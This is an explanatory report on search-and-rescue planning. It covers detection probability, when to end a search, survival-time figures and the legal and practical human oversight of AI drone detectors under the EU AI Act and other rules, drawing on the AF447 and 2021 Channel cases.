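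Choosing the probability of detection for the beacon search was difficult. The analysts estimated that a ship passing within 1,730 metres had a 90 per cent chance of hearing a working beacon. They capped the figure at 90 per cent for every sensor because manufacturers' and operators' estimates had proved optimistic in past searches. Earlier crashes suggested that a beacon had an 80 per cent chance of surviving. The ships therefore had a 92 per cent chance of hearing at least one of the two beacons if each survived or failed independently, and a 72 per cent chance if the crash would destroy both or neither. The analysts thought the second case more likely and settled on 77 per cent.

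| Assumption about the beacons | Probability of detection | What an empty search leaves of a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| They survive independently | 0.92 | 11% |
| They survive or fail together | 0.72 | 30% |
| The analysts' weighted average | 0.77 | 26% |
| Both are dead | 0 | 60% |

(The last column is an illustration, not a figure from the search.)

The analysts still had doubts, so they drew another map assuming both beacons were dead. On that map, the wreck lay in a high-probability area. Searchers found it on 3 April 2011, after one week, some 14,000 feet down, in water that the listening ships had covered thoroughly. The BEA recovered one beacon and connected it to a fully charged battery, but it gave no signal. For almost two years, the failure to hear beacons that probably never worked had made the right place look unlikely.

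Stone and colleagues say the BEA used the map based on 77 per cent to plan the 2011 search, so the discovery can't be credited entirely to the map with dead beacons. Three of the four analysts also work for Metron, a company that does this kind of analysis, and their claim that a better method in 2010 would have saved up to a year is hard to check. But they openly acknowledge their own shortcut, writing that they should have calculated the chance of beacon failure and the position of the wreck together. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) adds that this would have given a probability that the beacons were dead, as the brown jacket example did for the detector.

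A rescue coordinator can copy two other things the analysts did. Aircraft and ships had searched for almost six days before finding any floating debris, which seemed implausible if the search had worked as assumed. The analysts therefore gave that search a 70 per cent chance of having been ineffective for unknown reasons. The figure was a guess made after they knew the result, but it kept the days without a find from ruling out places where the wreck might be. They trusted the sonar searches more, at 90 per cent, partly because the sonar had picked up objects as small as oil drums on the seabed. On a mountain, a coordinator can make a similar check by seeing whether the detector flagged teammates it should have flagged.

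### A helicopter over the right water

In the early hours of 24 November 2021, a small boat carrying at least 33 people sank in the English Channel, and only two survived. The Cranston Inquiry (2026), the official British investigation, found that a rescue helicopter had probably flown over the area containing the swamped boat. Nobody had told its crew that the boat was sinking or that there might be people in the water. They flew lines 0.7 nautical miles apart, a suitable spacing for finding small boats. Because visibility was poor, they were unlikely to see anyone in the water unless they passed directly overhead.

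The helicopter's flight therefore had a reasonable probability of detecting a boat and a very low probability of detecting a person in the water. The coastguard had done no formal search planning, so it couldn't distinguish the two probabilities. The inquiry concluded that it was "not safe" to rely on the outcome when deciding to end the search. A team can make the same mistake with a detector that finds standing hikers but misses people lying under a ledge, if the team's map marks the area only as "searched".

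The coastguard stopped mainly because the coordinator on duty believed that another boat rescued that night was the missing one, although the details plainly didn't match. The empty search mattered less. The coordinator was overworked and had no break in a 12-hour shift, and staff commonly thought that callers from small boats exaggerated their distress. When the search found no sinking boat and the phone calls stopped, he did not seriously consider that everyone might be in the water.

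From 06:46 until 12:57 the coastguard did nothing to look for them. The inquiry's survival expert thought some were probably alive until about 07:00 and a smaller number until the early afternoon. The inquiry concluded that an adequate search that day would have saved more lives. According to the government's interim response, the Department for Transport's *Cranston Inquiry Report* (2026), the coastguard now gives each caller a unique identifier and matches it against every boat it rescues. A mountain rescue team searching for several people needs something similar, or it may end the search for one person because it has found another.

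### How coordinators decide to stop

The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Search Suspension & Termination* (2021), the British coastguard's procedure, quotes the international rules on when to end a search for good instead of suspending it. The 1979 search and rescue convention allows this only when there is no longer any reasonable hope of rescuing survivors. The International Aeronautical and Maritime Search and Rescue Manual, which coastguards around the world use, allows it either when more effort can't appreciably raise the chance of finding a survivor or when there is no reasonable probability that the person is still alive.

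Overestimating a detector can make further searching seem pointless. Suppose the coordinator starts with a 50 per cent chance that the missing person is in one zone, 30 per cent that he is in another, and 20 per cent that he is outside both. A drone scans both zones and gives no alerts. Let d be the probability that the detector flags him if he is in a scanned zone. If d is 0.891, the chance that he is outside both zones rises to 70 per cent, and the coordinator may start to suspect that he has left the area. If d is 0.003, that chance is still 20 per cent, and both zones still need searching.

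The same error distorts the judgement about risk to rescuers. The chance that another team will bring the missing person back alive is roughly the chance that he is alive, times the chance that he is in the zone, times the team's probability of detection. If these are 10, 60 and 80 per cent, the result is 4.8 per cent, or about 1 in 21. If a night scan has wrongly lowered the 60 to 14, the calculated chance falls to about 1 in 89. A team leader who would accept the risk of a loose slope at 1 in 21 might reasonably refuse it at 1 in 89.

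The Maritime and Coastguard Agency requires a review before a search ends. The coordinator rechecks the assumptions behind the search area, the clues, the calculations, the probability of detection for each completed search and how long the person could survive. She consults the crews, the other authorities and the next of kin, then decides with more senior commanders and records the reasons. The agency also warns against stopping just because it has become dark. Brookman and Deduck, of an Idaho mountain rescue unit, list similar considerations for searches on land, including the danger to rescuers, the weather, whether any leads remain, and whether teams have searched the likely scenarios again.

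This procedure is dated six weeks before the Channel disaster. It probably wouldn't have helped that morning even if staff had followed it, because they thought they were closing the record of a successful rescue. Staff have to check whether the people found are the people missing before they decide which procedure applies.

Families need to hear early that a search may stop. *Conclusion of SAR operations*, an Australian surf lifesaving procedure, requires the authority to brief the next of kin on the whole search, the conditions and the reasons before suspending it. It suggests telling them at least a day ahead, which gives them time to accept the decision or raise useful objections. For example, a brother who learns that the drone was searching for a red jacket may know that the jacket is still at home. Relatives shouldn't be made responsible for the decision, but the coordinator should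 tell them in plain words what the detector could not have detected.

The same record should list the conditions for reopening the search, and the team should write them before going home. Obvious conditions include a new sighting, a found rucksack, or a change in the ground, such as melting snow. A team that uses a detector should also list the discovery of a flaw in the detector. If a later test shows that it misses people in dark clothes, every zone it cleared in a search for someone in dark clothes is open again. Reopening those zones is only practical if the team has kept the photographs, so that people or better software can check them without another flight.

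### Survival time and the 51-hour figure

Coordinators would like to know after how many hours hope is no longer reasonable. The best-known attempt to work this out for searches like these is the Oregon study by Adams and colleagues. Their university reports that they reviewed all 4,244 missions that began in the state from 1997 to 2003 and kept those with a recorded outcome (OHSU, 2007). They built their model on 1,040 searches for 1,509 people from the earlier years and tested it on 1,262 searches for 1,778 people from the later years.

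Time since the report was the best predictor of survival. Survival was high among people found within 17 hours, moderate between 17 and 51 hours, and low after that. Of everyone found alive, 99 per cent were found within 51 hours. Survival was lower among people over 60, and among those missing from water activities rather than on land. The researchers had no data on illness or outdoor experience, and Adams warned against calling off every search at 51 hours.

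The 99 per cent is the share of survivors who were found within 51 hours. It does not mean that someone still missing after 51 hours has a 1 per cent chance of being alive. Suppose rescuers find 1,000 people alive, 10 of them after 51 hours. If they also find 40 people dead after 51 hours, then 10 of the 50 people found late, or 20 per cent, were alive. If they find 190 dead instead, that figure drops to 5 per cent, though the 99 per cent stays the same.

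A cut-off would also tend to produce records that support it. If coordinators stopped searching at 51 hours, nobody would find survivors after that, and the next set of records would make 51 hours seem more than long enough. The hours are also counted from when someone is reported missing. Nicola Ivaldo had been gone for two days before anyone raised the alarm, so a man in his position could be near the limit of how long he can survive when the count starts.

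For a team with a detector, the most serious problem is that the Oregon figures measure how survival fell during searches that used the methods of that time. If a detector spends the first two days scanning the right valley but can't see the person, 51 hours have passed with hardly any searching. The person may well be dead by then, but the coordinator can't count those hours as a failed search.

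Rescuers have quite different amounts of time in other emergencies, and only minutes when someone is buried by an avalanche. After earthquakes, according to *COVID-19 and the expanding role of international urban search and rescue*, people generally say that the chance of a live rescue falls dramatically after 72 or 96 hours, and the affected country decides when to move from rescue to recovery. Rescuers have pulled people alive from rubble long after that. At sea, the British coastguard calculates an upper limit for survival time, and the Cranston Inquiry found that, under this limit, the Channel search would have continued for at least the whole of 24 November.

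An upper limit on survival time is the right kind of figure, because half of people survive longer than the median. The limit still needs adjusting for the person's clothes, health and shelter, and the models behind it are unfinished. The Department for Transport says the US Coast Guard is leading a project to find out whether the international guidance on cold water needs to change.

### A form to complete before marking an area as searched

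The coordinator should fill in a short form for each area the detector has scanned, and the map should show the area as unsearched until she signs the form. Software can enter the times, heights and light levels. The example uses invented figures for the search for the woman missing in the valley of boulders and birches, where it got dark at 16:20.

| Line | What the coordinator enters | Example |
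|---|---|---|
| 1. Area and time | Boundaries, and when the drone took the photographs | Lower valley, 15:05 to 16:20 |
| 2. Target | Whom the search could have found, in what clothes and posture | Woman of 58, dark green jacket, possibly lying still |
| 3. Ground not seen | Share hidden by trees, overhangs or gaps in the flight | About 25% |
| 4. Conditions | Whether light, height and weather were within the tested range | Yes until 16:20; later photographs not included |
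| 5. Detector | Chance of flagging this target if visible, and the test it comes from | 50%, possibly 30 to 70; October field test |
| 6. People | Which alerts and unmarked photographs someone read, and the chance of accepting a real alert | All alerts, 150 unmarked photographs; 80% |
| 7. Signs of failure | Teammates or objects that the detector should have flagged | Flagged 5 of 8 teammates |
| 8. Probability of detection | Lines 3, 5 and 6 multiplied, as a range | 30%, possibly 18 to 42 |
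| 9. Chance left | The chance before and after, from the formula | 40% before; 32% after, possibly 28 to 35 |
| 10. Expiry and reopening | When the person could have moved in, and what would reopen the area | 20:00 if she can walk; any new clue, or a worse test result |
| 11. Decision | "Searched", or "scanned, needs another method", with a name and time | Scanned, needs a dog team |

Line 8 is the product of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.8. The drone searched the lower valley for over an hour without raising a useful alert, but the chance that the woman is there has fallen by only eight percentage points.

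If the coordinator can't fill in line 5 because nobody has tested the detector on such a target, she should enter zero. This may understate how well the detector did, but it keeps the area open until someone has searched it by a method whose results she knows. The photographs taken after 16:20 get their own form, with a zero on line 5 until people have examined them.

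## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

A coordinator who signs the form for a scanned area is judging ground she has mostly not seen. She relies on the pilot's photographs, the detector's alerts and the reviewers' answers. If someone later finds the missing woman dead there, her family will want to know who was responsible, and the coordinator's signature settles only part of that question.

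### What each person can answer for

Authority over a search varies from place to place, as the Italian rules for Monviso showed. American agencies generally use an incident command system, in which an incident commander runs the whole response and supervises whoever plans the search. In a small team, one person often does both jobs. A drone pilot has narrower authority. Under the ordinary US rules for small drones, the pilot has the final say over the flight, so a coordinator can ask for another pass but can't insist on it if the pilot considers the wind unsafe.

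Suppose a photograph shows the missing woman, but the detector raises no alert and the reviewer never opens it because the procedure is to open only marked photographs. Neither the reviewer nor the pilot who took the photograph can reasonably answer for that miss. The explanation should come mainly from whoever chose the detector, set its alert threshold and decided that unmarked photographs could stay closed, perhaps a year earlier. Many teams have no name for that job, so they should name it and assign it to someone.

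| Person | Can answer for | Can't fairly answer for alone |
|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | Staffing, and how much risk rescuers may take | One reviewer's misreading of a picture |
| Search coordinator | Where teams went, and how much weight she gave to an empty scan | A recall figure that the supplier measured badly |
| Drone pilot | Safe flying, height, and gaps in the coverage | What the detector did with the photographs |
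| Reviewer | The pictures she opened and her answers | Pictures that nobody asked her to open |
| Person in charge of the detector | The threshold, local tests, and the conditions in which the team may rely on it | Faults that the supplier hid |
| Supplier | The design, the instructions and the claimed performance | Use in conditions that the instructions clearly ruled out |

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

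The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The supplier (the "provider" in the Act) must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies them to a detector.

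| What overseers must be able to do | What that could mean in a search |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly | Know its recall in this light, and notice that it has missed three teammates |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Practise on wrong alerts and on photographs with unmarked people |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know that a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80 per cent chance |
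| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Dismiss an alert, or have people read every photograph |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Make the drone hover or land without losing the queue of alerts |

Laws rarely name a psychological bias, and the wording suits a search quite well because it singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for people's decisions. But awareness of the bias is a weak remedy. Warnings didn't reduce omissions in one of Skitka's experiments, and the right to override doesn't help when the system misses a person, because there is no output to override. Of the five abilities, the first does the most to protect someone the system can't detect.

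The organisation that uses the system (the "deployer") has duties too. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The article does not list time among these requirements, though a reviewer with five seconds for each alert may lack time more than anything else.

Article 14 also has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, for example by their face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The accompanying recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the system's operator to be one of the two. National or EU law can waive the rule for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

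An ordinary drone detector marks a shape as a possible person without identifying anyone, so the two-person rule doesn't apply to it. The rule could apply if a team compared faces in a crowd with a photograph of a missing child. The Act bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places, but it makes an exception for missing people, normally with prior authorisation. Even where the rule doesn't apply, a team can get much the same protection by having a second person check the detection independently before sending a crew onto dangerous ground.

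### Does the Act cover a drone detector?

Annex III of the AI Act lists the high-risk uses. For emergencies, these are evaluating and classifying emergency calls, dispatching first responders or setting their priority, and triaging emergency patients. As EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* points out, the Act doesn't ban these systems, but they have to meet extra requirements.

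The Copenhagen software would almost certainly be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include a nearly identical example, an AI assistant that listens to calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency. Leaving the decision to the call-taker doesn't change the classification, which depends on what the system is for. Software that only transcribes a call and picks out keywords isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

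A detector for missing people is harder to classify, and the draft has no example of one under this heading. Search and rescue organisations may count as first responders under the draft. A system that recommends where to send firefighters is high-risk in the draft, even though staff make the decision. By that reasoning, software that turned alerts into proposed assignments for rescue teams would probably also be high-risk.

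A display that combines data from rescuers and drones to show a commander where casualties are and how warm they are is the closest example to a detector that only marks photographs. The European Commission places this display within the high-risk use but exempts it because it presents facts without ranking the casualties. A supplier could argue that its detector does the same, or that it falls outside the list of high-risk uses because the rescuers are already on the mountain and the software doesn't dispatch anyone.

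That argument is reasonable, but it fits a detector less well than it fits the display. The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. A detector that reduces 2,600 photographs to a few dozen alerts strongly influences where people look. Under the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), a simple detector probably still escapes the high-risk rules. A court might disagree, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

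The draft puts systems used exclusively for search and rescue outside the border-control category, but they could still be high-risk under another category. A supplier might wrongly cite this exclusion as proof that its detector isn't high-risk at all. Under the draft, connected modules also count as one system, so a detector that isn't high-risk on its own can become part of a high-risk system when a team links it to dispatch software. A team that makes such a change itself may take on the supplier's legal duties.

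The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and EU law counts using personal data to predict someone's movements as profiling. Software that uses the habits of a man with dementia to predict where he will walk might therefore lose the exemption if it also helps to direct rescuers. A supplier that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system, so a team should ask to see this.

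### When the rules apply

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new date and gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

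The 2027 date generally applies to software that sorts emergency calls. The 2028 date will usually apply to triage software if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Systems already on the market before the rules apply can be exempt until someone significantly changes their design. In *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, datalawgy gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for such systems when public authorities use them. A fire service that buys a detector now could use it for years before any of these duties apply, so it should write the ones it wants into the contract.

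### Rules outside the EU

A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (M-25-21, April 2025) requires US federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it, train its operators and keep suitable human oversight. It binds agencies such as the Coast Guard, but not the county sheriffs and volunteers who run many searches on land. The White House can replace it without a vote in Congress. Any team can use the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, but it is voluntary.

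Britain has no general AI statute like the EU's, but its data-protection law binds rescue organisations that handle pictures of identifiable people. Its coastguard also has its own procedure for ending a search, which applies whether or not the search uses an AI detector. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, explains Article 14 of the EU's AI Act paragraph by paragraph, but it doesn't add to the law and isn't specific to emergency services. Wherever a team works, a public inquiry or a court applying ordinary negligence law may still examine what it did.

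### The case against relying on human oversight

Some researchers think rules like Article 14 can make matters worse. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, however, the operator takes the blame and the technology is protected. In one of her cases, the crash of Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots didn't understand the situation they were left with, and much of the coverage focused on their errors.

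The second Patriot shootdown fits her description, because the army board recommended reprimanding an officer who had only moments to abort the missile.

In a search, the wording of a supplier's manual could shift blame onto the person reviewing the AI's results. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how closely people followed the instructions. Suppose a supplier writes "the operator must verify every result". Nobody can do that with 8,000 photographs in an afternoon, but after a death the supplier can point to that instruction, which the reviewer will have broken.

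In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. In his view, the promise of oversight then makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for it. He proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both.

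Green's objection is weaker for the detector's alerts than for the people it misses. A detector with thousands of false alarms is useless until people sort them, so human review of alerts clearly helps. But missed people trigger no alert, so for them a promise that "a human checks every alert" is the false comfort he describes. A formal public review would be too much for a dozen volunteers with one drone, but they could publish their test results and let another team criticise them.

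Even critics of oversight need someone to be accountable. In *Better together*, Corrêa identifies a claim in the research literature that oversight can create accountability because it assigns the task to particular people. A detector can't explain itself to a family or an inquiry, or decide that an existing rule makes no sense in tonight's fog. If no named person has the power to stop using it, a fault everybody has noticed may continue for months.

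That reply works only if the named person could have acted differently. To do so, she needs time to look and think. She also needs information beyond the detector's label, which the crew that shot down the Tornado largely lacked. Finally, she needs the authority to reject a proposal or stop using the detector without asking the person who bought it, and training that included examples of the detector's mistakes.

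If one of these is missing, responsibility should move to whoever could have provided it. An incident commander who gives two reviewers 5,000 alerts and one hour has allowed 1.4 seconds for each alert, and should answer for what the reviewers miss. A reviewer who had time and a clear picture but didn't bother to look is still responsible. Planted cases can help distinguish these situations by showing whether anyone in the reviewer's position would have caught the error.

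### What to record for a severe decision

The team should make a short record whenever it decides to send people onto dangerous ground, change the whole search plan, order an evacuation or end the search. It should also record a decision to do nothing. The example returns to the search for the woman with the blue rucksack, and its details are invented.

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| What the person saw, including marks, scores, warnings, the software version and the threshold | Frames from 16:38 and 16:46; alert marked "possible"; no reliability figure for this light |
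| What they knew from elsewhere | Her sister recognised the rucksack; the rocks are wet |
| Who decided, and who could refuse | The coordinator decided; the team leader agreed to go |
| How long they had | The call came at 16:48 and the decision at 16:56; full darkness expected at 17:30 |
| What else they considered, and why they rejected it | Waiting for a thermal drone at 18:00; too cold to wait |
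| What nobody had searched | The west bank; 310 unread photographs taken after 16:20 |

Software should save the screen as it looked at the time, since an updated detector might mark the same photograph differently. The coordinator can add her reasons by voice in half a minute. She should do so before anyone knows the outcome, because a decision to wait looks much worse once people learn the woman was alive. The last row matters most if the search fails, because the next team can use it to decide where to start.

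INNOQ's *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, an unofficial summary of the Act, gives a six-month minimum for keeping logs. That is too short for a search. Rescuers found Nicola Ivaldo more than ten months after he disappeared, and a team that deleted its records after six months would have lost those from the autumn before the search resumed. Teams need to keep the photographs and logs from an unsolved case for as long as someone might reopen it.

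### Photographs of other people

Keeping photographs for that long intrudes on the privacy of the people in them. A drone looking for one person also photographs hikers, people's gardens and perhaps someone sunbathing, all without consent. European and British data-protection law allows organisations to use personal data when they need it to protect someone's life, so privacy is seldom a good reason to delay an urgent flight, though it does justify limiting what happens to the pictures afterwards.

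The team can restrict access to the original pictures and set a date to review whether it still needs them. It should blur bystanders before using pictures for training or publicity, but only after reviewers have examined the originals, because someone who looks like a bystander could be the missing person. The team should take particular care when sharing pictures with online volunteers, since one of them might post a picture of a body before the family knows.

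The team should also decide in advance who else may receive the alerts. If a detector that finds people in distress at sea also sends its alerts to a border patrol, the draft EU guidelines would no longer treat it as purely a rescue system. People in trouble may start hiding from a drone if they think it will report them.
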